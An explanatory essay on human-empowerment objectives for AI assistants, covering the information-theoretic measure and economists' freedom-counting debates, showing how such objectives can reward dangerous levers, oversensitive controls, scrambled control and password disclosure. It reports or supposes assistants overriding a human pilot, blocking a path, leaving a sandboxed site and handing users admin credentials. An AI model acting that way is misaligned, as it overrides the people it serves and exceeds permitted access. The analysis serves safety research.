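# How rewarding an AI for human empowerment can favor dangerous or irreversible options

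## What it means for an assistant to maximize human empowerment

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, human empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can determine later states of the world. Some researchers propose that an AI assistant should try to increase it. The assistant would expand the range of outcomes people can bring about and let them choose which to pursue, instead of guessing what they want. A training or planning goal of this kind is called a human-empowerment objective.

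Suppose a person needs an assistant to unlock a control panel with three switches. One controls the lights, one controls the ventilation, and the third turns on the sprinklers over an archive of paper records, permanently ruining them. While the panel is locked, the person can't change anything. Once the assistant unlocks it, she can set the switches in eight ways, each with a different result. By the usual measure, unlocking the panel greatly increases her empowerment, even though the archive is destroyed in four of the eight results.

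The main reason to reward an AI for human empowerment is that the standard approach, in which the assistant infers a person's goals from behavior and then pursues them, is hard. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people act in ways that serve their own goals poorly, sometimes do not know what those goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that optimizes a wrong guess can do harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the best-known framework, the assistance game, in which an AI learns a person's hidden utility function through interaction. This requires that such a function exist and be identifiable from what the person does, and the paper cites work arguing that human goals keep changing and are not identifiable.

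Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe an everyday version of the problem. A coding assistant proposes a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then spends time repairing the part that rested on a wrong assumption. They trained the assistant to write only what a language model finds predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make, so that her next keystrokes matter more. In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than the same model without the training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). This is decent evidence that the approach can produce a helpful assistant, but it isn't evidence about the archive switch, because nothing in the coding exercises could do permanent damage.

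### Measuring control in bits

The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment*. They treated an agent as a sender, its actions as the signal, and what happens afterwards as the message received. The more of the signal that gets through, the more control the agent has.

Let A be the person's action, here the setting of the three switches, and let S' be the state of the building afterwards. The entropy H(S') is the uncertainty about that state:

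H(S') = −Σ p(s') log₂ p(s')

It is 0 bits if only one state can occur and 3 bits if eight states are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(S'|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows what the person did. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A)

This is the number of bits of the outcome that the action determines. If the person sets each switch by flipping a coin, and every switch works, then H(S') is 3, H(S'|A) is 0, and her actions determine all 3 bits. If the ventilation switch instead has a loose contact, the fan runs or stays off at random whatever she does. The building still ends up in one of eight equally likely states, but someone who knows how she set the switches cannot tell whether the fan is on, so H(S'|A) is 1 and her actions determine only 2 bits.

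Mutual information depends on habits. A person who never touches the panel leaves the building in the same state every day, so H(S') is 0 and the mutual information is 0 too, even with the panel wide open. To capture what she could do, the definition takes the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions, that is, over all probability distributions p(a):

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S')

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the maximization treats the agent as completely free to act, however it actually behaves. This matters for safety because someone who would never touch the archive switch and someone who is likely to hit it with an elbow both have 3 bits of empowerment in front of this panel.

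When each action has only one possible outcome, knowing the action means knowing the outcome, so H(S'|A) is 0 and only H(S') is left to maximize. Entropy is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, each with probability 1/N, which gives log₂ N. Eight outcomes give 3 bits, sixteen would give 4, and the locked panel, with its single outcome, gives 0. Empowerment in this case is the base-2 logarithm of the option count (the number of distinct outcomes a person can reach), so two actions with the same result count only once.

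Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as the same. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. Someone who looks only at the page sees one outcome, while someone who also feels the hand move perceives two. Their definition counted only what the agent itself can later perceive. As Jacob Cannell (2022) noted in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an agent can therefore score well by standing in front of a mirror, where it can see its every movement. Later authors often measure control over the state of the world instead, as the panel example does.

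The other choice is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. With a horizon of n, A becomes a sequence of n actions and S' the state at the end. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can stay put or move in four directions. At a horizon of five steps, empowerment runs from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares to 5.52 in the best ones, which corresponds to 11 and 46 reachable squares. A short horizon leaves out anything just beyond it. At one step, only the walls right next to the agent matter, so a tiny closed room can score as well as an open field. A longer horizon isn't always better, though. At 100 steps the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one over another.

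### From bacteria to assistants

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a single utility function that would fit any organism, not a goal for an assistant. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. They also acknowledged that their measure ignores usefulness. If a creature living in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, maximizing empowerment preserves both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is "useful" for anything. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) had a robot choose actions that raise a human's empowerment, which in simulation leads it to shield the person from obstacles and threats. They offered this as a heuristic, secondary to the robot's main job, and said it was not a complete account of ethical behavior. Later work developed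 assistants that learn to do something similar, including Du and colleagues (2020), Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), Myers and colleagues (2024), Ellis and colleagues (2025) and the experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). In 2026 Heitzig and Potham proposed replacing channel capacity with a measure based on the goals a person could attain.

### The argument that almost every goal needs power

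Cannell makes the boldest case for the objective, starting from instrumental convergence, the observation that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Whatever a person wants to achieve in thirty years, she will probably do better with health, wealth, knowledge and allies. Cannell adds that the further ahead one plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble each other, and that empowerment estimates the part they share. He argues that, for a wide class of values, planning for power converges to planning for a person's true values as the discount factor approaches 1, meaning that the future counts almost as much as the present. He concludes that an AI can do without a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

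If that is right, it also addresses the usual worry that proxies diverge from the real target when a system optimizes them hard, because on Cannell's account, plans for nearly all goals converge on empowerment. The "almost" in his title covers short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, which uses resources without increasing the person's power. He would have the AI learn such preferences separately.

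In response to Cannell's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI maximizing his empowerment would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long view favors saving, and suggested tuning the discount rate to match a human one. Another commenter cited a lunar-landing game from Du and colleagues, in which an AI copilot helps a human pilot. When the designers weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game is too short, and that with limited fuel and years of life after the landing, hovering would be a poor way to keep one's options open.

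That reply works for the lander, since a safe landing leads to more options later. It works less well for the commenter's other examples, such as a tourist who boards a submarine or a protester who has herself tied to a tree. These people give up options on purpose and may never get back anything that the measure would count.

Myers and colleagues have proved a more careful version of Cannell's claim. Their measure, effective empowerment, drops the maximization and captures the influence of the person's actual behavior. Over a long enough horizon, it gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward the person obtains. The proof requires that the person choose better actions more often than worse ones, which seems reasonable. It also requires that her possible goals be spread evenly over all states of the world and that she be able to reach every state eventually. In the building with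 the archive, an even spread makes her as likely to want the records destroyed as to want them kept. And if every state must be reachable from every other, no action can be irreversible, since an irreversible action puts some earlier states out of reach. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't apply to the archive switch.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also gives a direct counterexample to the idea that more empowerment always means more ability to get what one wants. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant can connect one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven toggles that don't affect any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one toggle or none, so she has eight choices per step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable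 histories, or 9 bits. (This example counts whole histories, whereas the panel example counted final states.) The second interface lets her reach any of the four goals. She can reach one at the first, second or third step, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore connects the toggles, which leaves her unable to reach any goal, although the second interface would have let her reach any of the four with certainty.

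This is probably not very typical. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked states in 1,000 random environments by empowerment and by a goal-based score, and found that the two orders were fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. But every outcome in those environments was a possible goal, so there were no useless controls to pursue. Real buildings, computers and institutions have many controls that a given person has no use for.

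The toggles are harmless, but the archive switch is a dangerous lever. A lever is anything that lets a single human action have a large effect on the world. Channel capacity depends on how many outcomes there are and how reliably a person can select them, but not on what any outcome is worth. An assistant that maximizes it therefore has no reason to treat a dangerous lever differently from a harmless one with the same capacity.

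## Counting reachable outcomes gives credit for harmful ones

The control panel's eight settings already give the person using it 3 bits of empowerment. Suppose the assistant can add a button that produces a ninth result. In one version, the button opens a public library on the ground floor. In another, it sets off demolition charges and leaves a ruin. Either way, she can now choose among nine outcomes, and log₂ 9 is about 3.17, so the button adds about 0.17 bits.

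In general, adding one outcome to N existing ones raises empowerment by

log₂(N + 1) − log₂ N = log₂(1 + 1/N)

The demolition button adds 0.17 bits of empowerment for someone with eight outcomes, 0.0014 bits for someone with a thousand, and a full bit for someone with only one. It therefore adds most for people who control very little else. If the panel is locked, the assistant can raise her empowerment just as much by handing her the detonator as by giving her a working light switch. It would also trade the library for two distinguishable ways of wrecking the building, because ten outcomes are more than nine.

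### A versatile tool earns more than a doomsday button

Now suppose she uses the panel once a day, and each day's setting leaves its own lasting trace. After n days there are 8ⁿ distinct endings, or 3n bits. A button that destroys everything adds only one more ending, because the ruin looks the same whenever she presses the button and whatever she did before. The increase is

log₂(8ⁿ + 1) − log₂ 8ⁿ = log₂(1 + 8⁻ⁿ)

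which comes to 0.17 bits for one day, 0.02 for two and 0.003 for three. Over ten days it is about a billionth of a bit.

A cutting machine, by contrast, can damage the building in eight recognizably different ways and leave it standing. Each day she can choose one of the eight settings or make one of the eight cuts. If every sequence of choices again leads to a distinguishable ending, two days now allow 16 × 16 = 256 endings instead of 64, or 8 bits instead of 6. All 192 of the new endings include at least one cut. The gain of 2 bits is roughly 90 times the gain from the demolition button.

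An option-maximizing assistant therefore has a much stronger reason to provide tools that can do many specific kinds of damage than to bring about an apocalypse. Software for breaking into other people's computers is a plausible example, since the user can choose which machine to break into and what to do to it.

Still, 0.02 bits is more than zero. If the demolition button costs nothing and the objective contains nothing else, the assistant installs it. A penalty slightly above 0.02 bits would be enough to stop that, while stopping the cutting machine would take a penalty of more than 2. (All these figures are for having the button. Once she has pressed it, she has few options left.)

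### The result depends on how finely one describes the world

The calculation so far treated all ruins as one outcome. Nothing in the mathematics requires this. For a single use of the panel, the same demolition button can be worth nothing or almost 7 bits, depending on which differences the designer decides to record:

| What the description records | Outcomes without the button | Outcomes with it | Added bits |
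|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the lights are on | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The eight results and one kind of ruin | 8 | 9 | 0.17 |
| Only whether the building is standing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The eight results and a thousand kinds of ruin, from which she can choose | 8 | 1,008 | 6.98 |

A coarse description of the outcomes can make a destructive option look better or worse. If it records only which lights are on, a ruin counts as the same outcome as a dark building, so the button adds nothing. If it records only whether the building survives, the eight ordinary outcomes count as one, and the button gives her the only choice she has.

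The last row applies only if she can choose the kind of ruin. If the charges instead scatter the rubble at random in one of a thousand ways, pressing the button adds only one distinguishable action, so channel capacity is 3.17 bits. A simple count of the states that might follow gives 1,008, or 9.98 bits, because it includes all thousand arrangements of the rubble even though she can't choose among them.

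A designer could try to use this freedom for safety by counting all harmful outcomes as one, or by counting each as the same as some outcome the person can already reach. This can reduce the credit for making a harmful outcome reachable to zero. But it can't penalize the assistant for doing so, because a new outcome either adds to the count or leaves it unchanged. The designer also has to decide first which outcomes are harmful, and the objective was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

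### The economists' argument about counting

Economists had much the same argument about thirty years earlier, over how to measure a person's freedom. Standard consumer theory judges a set of options only by the one the person picks. Amartya Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that, under this theory, a person is exactly as well off as before if every option except her favorite disappears. Economists who thought she had lost something needed a way to measure how much freedom a set of options offers.

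Pattanaik and Xu (1990) approached the problem with axioms. Write A ~ B if two sets offer the same freedom and A ≻ B if A offers more. They proposed three conditions:

- No choice: if a person has only one option, it makes no difference which one it is, so {x} ~ {y}.
- More is better: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they compare.

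Each of these sounds reasonable enough, but together they allow only one ranking, by the number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle."

The proof can be illustrated with harmful options. The no-choice axiom gives {library} ~ {ruin} and {park} ~ {crater}. By independence, adding the park to both sides of the first gives {library, park} ~ {ruin, park}, and adding the ruin to both sides of the second gives {ruin, park} ~ {ruin, crater}. Therefore {library, park} ~ {ruin, crater}. The same steps show that any two sets of equal size offer equal freedom. Since two options offer more freedom than one, independence then implies that every larger set offers more freedom than every smaller one.

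Empowerment satisfies all three conditions when the effects of actions are certain, because it ranks sets by log₂ N. It therefore gives 0 bits to anyone with only one possible outcome, whether that outcome is a comfortable life or a prison cell.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find which one leads to counting options. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, the only additional possibility is a ranking that treats all sets as equal. If independence holds for adding options but not for removing them, a ranking can also count options up to a cap and ignore any beyond it. With a cap of eight, an assistant would have no reason to add either a demolition button or a library to a panel that already has eight results. Below the cap, every option still counts equally. The ranking can't take the quality of the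 options into account as long as the no-choice axiom stands, and Foster concludes that this axiom is the key to the result.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, criticizes the same axiom with an example. One option guarantees adequate food and basic liberties, and another means starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. Even when each is the only option available, it seems wrong to say that they offer equal freedom. The suggested repair is to give each option x a weight α(x) and add up the weights instead of counting options. Dropping the no-choice axiom while keeping the other two allows this. But the weights must be positive, because every new option must still increase freedom, so weighting reduces the credit for harmful options without removing it. If a ruin has a weight of 0.01, it counts a hundredth as much as an ordinary option, and a hundred distinguishable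 ruins count as much as the library.

Klemisch-Ahlert also tried to deal with options that are nearly the same, which Pattanaik and Xu had acknowledged their framework could not recognize. Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in a space, where a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the old ones (the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them). A brightness setting halfway between two existing settings adds nothing, so adding many intermediate settings does not inflate the measure. But the demolition button would still almost always count as added freedom, because a ruin is so unlike any ordinary state of a building that it would usually lie outside the hull.

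Sen raised a more fundamental objection in the 1987 lecture, before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem. He argued that deciding how much different capabilities matter is "inescapably evaluational," and that this includes valuing the set from which a person chooses. Foster gives an example based on Sen's later work, in which the options in one set are "great," "terrific" and "wonderful," and those in the other are "bad," "awful" and "dismal." Counting ranks the two sets equally because each has three options. It's hard to believe that this measures anything people care about when they ask for more freedom.

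One reply is to value a set of options by its best option. Then the demolition button adds nothing, because the person would never press it. This keeps the attractive idea that more options can't hurt, but it assumes she has full information and full control over what she picks. Foster considers cases where she doesn't make the choice. Suppose each of the eight ordinary results is worth 1 and the ruin is worth −100. The best option is worth 1 with or without the button. If the choice among the nine is random, the average value falls from 1 to about −10, and if an enemy chooses, the value is −100. Counting options relies on a similar assumption. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu leave no possibility of ending up with an undesirable option by accident.

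Another reply accounts for uncertainty about what the person will want. Foster proposes that one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. In Sen's example, suppose every possible preference ranks the three good options above the three bad ones. Adding "dismal" to a set that already contains "great" then adds no freedom, but adding "terrific" does, because the person might turn out to prefer it. This seems to be what people mean when they say that options are valuable because they don't yet know what they will want.

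The result depends on which preferences are allowed. If every logically possible preference is allowed, some rank the ruin first, so adding it increases freedom. Foster also describes a version by Kenneth Arrow, which gives each preference a probability and averages the value of the best option. When all preferences are possible and equally likely, Arrow's version can reduce to counting options, because each option has the same chance of being the favorite.

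The best defense of counting is that it makes sense for someone who knows nothing about what people want. Foster reads Pattanaik and Xu's theorem roughly this way, as an account of how little one can say with very thin information. He adds that once information about preferences is available, supporters of the no-choice axiom have to explain why they ignore it. The defense fails for an AI assistant because it can know something about what people want. It may not know whether a particular archivist wants the lights on, but it can know that almost nobody wants the archive destroyed. Using that knowledge requires a modest amount of the value learning that the empowerment approach hoped to avoid. That seems reasonable, and it is far easier than inferring everything the archivist wants.

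### An assistant trained on reachable states

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant with something close to the simple count. The assistant helped another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal, and its reward rose with the number of states the leader could reach in n steps. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that this reward is simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the leader's states, not its actions. For the same reason, the reward can give credit for states that the leader can't deliberately bring about, like the thousand random arrangements of rubble.

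In one task, a door on a small grid separated the leader from part of the world. The assistant learned to open it because the squares on the other side raised the count. In another, the leader's reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel and the assistant only had to stay out of the way, but with a short horizon it blocked the entrance.

With the same five moves as in the maze of 100 squares, an agent in the open can reach five squares in one step. In a tunnel one square wide it can reach three, and at the dead end only two. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore calculates that the leader's options will drop from 5 to 2, or from 2.32 bits to 1, if the leader walks to the reward, and it prevents this. With a longer horizon, the leader has time to walk back out, so entering the tunnel reduces the leader's options much less, and the assistant moves aside. Franzmeyer and colleagues used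 horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The discount factor also matters a great deal, because at 0.1 the options the leader will have three steps from now count for a thousandth of those available immediately, while at 0.7 they count for about a third.

The blocked tunnel and the demolition button have the same cause, which is that the assistant counts the states the leader can reach without considering their value. The leader most wanted to reach the square with the reward, but the assistant counted it as one more state, and one with few neighbors. The longer horizon helped because the leader could leave the tunnel again, but the assistant still hadn't learned that the square was valuable. Neither task had anything destructive for the leader to reach, so neither tested whether the assistant would open a door that led to something terrible. The counting rule implies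 that it would, because harmful states add to the count like any others.

The researchers also used a game of tag, in which assistants had to protect the leader from pursuers. Cannell reports in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that assistants trained to increase the leader's choice did better than assistants trained directly on the task, perhaps because they received more frequent feedback. This result isn't evidence for counting outcomes, because in tag the researchers replaced the count with the entropy of the leader's next action. A leader who is equally likely to run in any of four directions scores 2 bits, and one with a single way to escape scores about 0. The measure works well for detecting a cornered leader, but a leader who knows exactly where she wants to go and heads straight there also scores 0, even if every route is open.

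## Small human actions with large effects

Each switch on the control panel has only two positions. With a continuous control, such as a steering wheel or a throttle, empowerment depends largely on gain, or how much the world changes for a given change in the person's action.

Suppose the panel also has a dial for the temperature of the archive. Turning it A notches from the middle changes the temperature by gA degrees, where g is the gain, and drafts add a random amount Z:

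S' = gA + Z

Let P be the variance of the dial positions she uses and N the variance of the drafts. P needs a limit because, as Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) point out in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, the mutual information between continuous quantities has no upper bound without one.

If A and Z are independent and both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), then S' does too, with variance g²P + N. A Gaussian with variance V has entropy ½ log₂(2πeV). Someone who knows where the dial stands is uncertain only about the drafts, so

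H(S') = ½ log₂(2πe(g²P + N))

H(S'|A) = ½ log₂(2πeN)

For a given variance, no distribution has more entropy than the Gaussian, so she can't do better by using the dial in some other pattern. The difference between the two lines is therefore the channel capacity:

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

If P = N = 1, a typical turn is one notch and a typical draft changes the temperature by one degree. A gain of 1 then gives 0.5 bits, a gain of 10 gives 3.3, and a gain of 100 gives 6.6, which is about what she would get from a free choice among 100 certain outcomes. Once the gain is large, each doubling adds about one bit.

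At a gain of 100, turning the dial one notch changes the temperature by 100 degrees. If someone brushes against the dial and moves it a tenth of a notch, the archive warms by 10 degrees, compared with a tenth of a degree at a gain of 1. The formula doesn't penalize this sensitivity. An assistant that maximizes capacity would replace a less sensitive dial with a more sensitive one whenever it could easily do so, even though the person can already set every temperature she needs.

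### Several controls, and systems that amplify

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, extended this calculation to systems with many controls, where an action may take effect much later. They start from a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry is a derivative, ∂x/∂a, which gives the change in one feature of a later state per unit of change in one earlier action. The mathematics then splits the matrix into independent directions. Each direction is a combination of actions that produces its own combination of effects, magnified by a factor known as a singular value. Each works like a separate dial, and the capacities add up:

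C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where Σσᵢ = P

Here σᵢ is the part of the total power P that goes into direction i, and ρᵢ replaces g²/N. The paper calls ρᵢ a singular value, but it must be the squared singular value divided by the noise to match the formula for one dial. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

The maximum is over ways of dividing the power among the directions, and most of it goes to the sensitive ones. Suppose P is 1, the heating dial has a ρ of 100 and a ventilation dial has a ρ of 1. The best division puts 99.5% of the power into heating, for a total of 3.33 bits, which is hardly more than the heating dial gives alone. Now let the assistant multiply one of the two gains by ten. Doing this to the ventilation raises the total to 5.67 bits, and doing it to the heating raises it to 6.64. The assistant does better by making the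 most sensitive control even more sensitive. (With much more power available, the two improvements would be worth about the same.)

The formula holds only for small actions, because it assumes that an action's effect is proportional to its size. Tiomkin and colleagues chose this case deliberately. An agent with unlimited force can push a controllable system anywhere, so what a weak agent can do is more interesting. Small actions also matter for accidents, where a slight movement does the damage.

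How much a slight movement matters later depends on whether the system amplifies it. Lyapunov exponents measure this amplification. If two trajectories start a small distance δ apart, the distance after time t is roughly δe^(λt), where λ is the exponent. Small differences grow if λ is positive and die out if it is negative. Tiomkin and colleagues define control Lyapunov exponents, which count only the differences that the agent's actions can produce. They derive these exponents from the same sensitivity matrix, using the effect of an early action on a very late state.

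If the effect of a push doubles every second, the gain after ten seconds is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and with P/N = 1 the push carries 10 bits. If the effect halves every second instead, the same push carries less than a millionth of a bit after ten seconds. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby found this kind of fading in their linear example, where only the recent part of the control signal contributed to capacity, whereas in an unstable system the early part can contribute the most.

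### Balancing at the unstable point

For example, gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back after a nudge but carries an upright one further in the direction of the nudge, so a weak push can determine which way an upright pendulum falls.

Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a controller that could apply a torque of at most 1 newton-meter, too weak to lift the pendulum directly. At each moment it chose the action that led to the highest empowerment, looking half a second ahead. It received no reward for getting the pendulum upright. It swung the pendulum back and forth at full torque for about 13 seconds, until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, and then held it there with tiny corrections. The same method balanced a pole on a moving cart and solved the much harder problem of balancing a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

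This result is impressive and not dangerous in itself. An upright pendulum is a standard model of human walking, and many useful things would fall over if nobody corrected them. The controller also kept the pendulum from toppling. Capacity requires actions to have effects that are both large and predictable, which is probably also why the copilot in the lunar-landing game steadied the craft.

In the simulations, the same controller chose the position and did the balancing. The problem arises when those roles are split. Under a human-empowerment objective, the AI chooses the position, but only the person's actions count toward the score. If the AI corrected her every wobble, her movements would no longer affect the outcome and her empowerment would drop. The objective therefore rewards the AI for putting her at the unstable point and leaving the corrections to her.

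The unstable point can also be social. Suppose a person sits on a committee of nine that decides by majority vote. If the other eight agree, her vote changes nothing and she has 0 bits of control over the decision. If they are split four to four, her vote settles it and she has 1 bit. An assistant rewarded for her empowerment, if it could influence the others, would earn more by keeping them evenly divided. Similarly, if her next message decides whether two armies fight, a peaceful settlement that no longer depended on her would lower her empowerment score.

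People often want this kind of influence, and a deciding vote can be good, but only if the person who holds it is attentive and well informed. Capacity is the same whether or not she is.

### Control and random noise

Random drafts lower the person's empowerment, as the loose contact in the ventilation switch did, because the noise N is in the denominator of the one-dial formula. At a gain of 10, raising the variance of the drafts from 1 to 100 cuts capacity from 3.33 bits to 0.5, so an assistant can't raise the score just by making the building erratic.

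This protection is weaker when the noise enters before the amplification. Suppose the dial is loose and wobbles at random by about a tenth of a notch, which is a variance of 0.01. A higher gain magnifies the wobble together with the person's intended turns, so the capacity becomes

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/(0.01g² + N))

With P and N still equal to 1, capacity is 2.84 bits at a gain of 10 and 3.32 bits at a gain of 100. It levels off near 3.33 bits but never falls as the gain rises. Raising the gain from 10 to 100 increases the assistant's reward by about half a bit, while the typical random swing in the archive grows from 1.4 degrees to 10. Capacity depends on how large the noise is relative to her influence, but the paper's concern is the absolute size of the swings.

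Some practical systems give up even the basic distinction between control and noise. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, needed a measure fast enough to compute while a person was playing a game, and computing capacity was too slow. They simulated a few random action sequences from the current state (ten, in the landing game) and took the variance of the states at the end, S_f. The assistant's reward was then

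R = R_original + c · Var(S_f)

where R_original covers general aims such as avoiding collisions and c sets the weight of the empowerment term. For the dial, the variance is g²P + N. The noise is now added to the score instead of reducing it. With P = 1, three versions of the archive come out as follows:

| Situation | Gain | Noise variance N | Variance of the outcome | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
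| Working dial, steady room | 10 | 1 | 101 | 3.33 |
| Working dial, drafty room | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Disconnected dial, faulty heater | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The two measures rank the situations in opposite orders. The archive that scores highest on variance is the one where the temperature swings erratically and the person can do nothing.

Du and colleagues wrote that the proxy assumes homogeneous noise and a strong signal, and that it is sensitive to noise that varies from state to state. If N is the same everywhere, variance and capacity both rise with gain and rank situations identically. The proxy did fairly well in a grid world where a simulated person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person was in a corner, she reached her goal in 99% of trials under the proxy, taking 8.8 steps on average, and in 100% under a direct calculation of empowerment,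 taking 5.2. The failures occurred because the assistant occasionally blocked the goal. But the grid contained nothing like a faulty heater, so it didn't test whether the proxy could distinguish control from noise.

Even with uniform noise, using variance as a proxy for capacity changes how strongly the assistant pursues sensitive controls. Raising the gain from 10 to 11 adds 0.14 bits of capacity, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.014. The same steps add 21 and 201 to the variance. Capacity therefore gives diminishing returns to sensitivity, which a fixed penalty per unit of gain could eventually outweigh, but variance gives increasing returns. A designer who replaces capacity with variance to save computing time makes dangerous controls considerably more attractive to the assistant.

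*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found the same difference between variety and control in AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. On a customer-service benchmark, the agents' estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their success. The variety of states they visited had a correlation of −0.71 with success, because the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. The comparison covered only three models in two domains, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the direction matches the mathematical prediction.

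### Control that the person cannot use

Capacity also doesn't depend on whether the person knows which action leads to which result. Suppose the assistant rewires the three switches so that each of the eight settings produces a different one of the eight results, in an order she doesn't know. There are 40,320 ways to do this, and each gives her 3 bits. Relabeling the results one-to-one doesn't change the probabilities, so H(S'), H(S'|A) and their difference stay the same.

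With the original wiring, she could turn on the lights knowing the archive was safe, but after a random rewiring, whatever she tries has an even chance of destroying it, because four of the eight results do. She might learn the new wiring by trial and error, though probably not before losing the archive.

A commenter on Cannell's LessWrong essay turned this into a more extreme objection. An AI that maximizes the mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world could force her to sit in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Encryption gives each input a different output, which nobody can predict without the key. Every keystroke would have an enormous effect, so by this measure she would be in complete control, but she would have no idea what she was choosing.

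The commenter concluded that most one-to-one mappings from actions to futures don't amount to a person deciding the future according to her values. The commenter also concluded that the box scores higher than an AI that respects her wishes, because she might want less power. She might want other people to have some, worry that power would corrupt her, or want to be unable to "destroy the sun with a typo."

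The objection is sound, and it applies to the effective empowerment of Myers and colleagues as well as to channel capacity, because scrambling preserves mutual information for any pattern of behavior. As long as she keeps typing varied things, the box passes all that variety on to the universe. Her score would drop only if she noticed that her actions made no sense and stopped.

Song and colleagues observed milder cases of useless control. In the retail part of the customer-service benchmark, the smaller models, which succeeded at only 3 to 7% of tasks, invented many invalid tool calls. Different calls produced different error messages, so the agent's actions determined what came back, and estimated empowerment was higher for the worse models. In another benchmark, one model went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40% of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit. This raised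 its measured empowerment while it failed the tasks.

### Passwords and access

Cannell acknowledged a related problem in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The sequences of actions that channel capacity counts include typing the keys to other people's cryptocurrency, worth billions of dollars, which anyone could physically do today. By a naive calculation, that fortune is about as accessible to you as the money in your own bank account, since the key doesn't take much longer to type, but in practice nobody can find the key.

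His remedy is to count only the states that a person could plausibly reach, given a realistic model of what she can compute. He also argues that the problem matters little for safety, because any powerful AI will have to solve it to estimate its own influence. A good enough model of this kind would also handle the encrypting box, since she can't work out what to type there either. But the assistant would then need to know a good deal about what she understands, more than it needs to know to compute channel capacity.

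Whether an assistant has a reason to reveal a password depends on whether it uses the naive or the realistic version of empowerment. In the naive version, a keypad on the demolition button offers no protection once the horizon is long enough to type the code. The person could already enter the right digits, so telling her the code doesn't increase her empowerment, and the assistant has no reason to reveal it or keep it secret. In a realistic version, learning the code gives her a new option, so the assistant is rewarded for telling her.

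Song and colleagues provide some evidence that measured empowerment rises with access. Using records of what agents saw and did, their estimator learns to pick the true later observation from a set of decoys, given the current observation with and without the agent's action. The more the action helps, the higher the estimate. In small games where they could calculate empowerment directly, the estimates followed it closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

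They then modified a simulated shopping site so that its administration panel required a login, and the agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, and failed without that memory. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The score approximates mutual information, which can't be negative, so the minus sign is an approximation error. The difference was clear for passwords alone (0.154 bits against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a correct username doesn't grant access without the correct password.

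Song and colleagues see this as a way to monitor AI agents, since a jump in empowerment could reveal that an agent has gained access it shouldn't have. That seems like a good use. They measured the agents' own empowerment, not a human user's, and they didn't train anything to increase it. But if developers rewarded an assistant for a user's empowerment, estimated the same way, the assistant would have a reason to find the hidden page and give her the administrator's password, even if she didn't need it for her work.

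## Irreversible actions: having the option and using it

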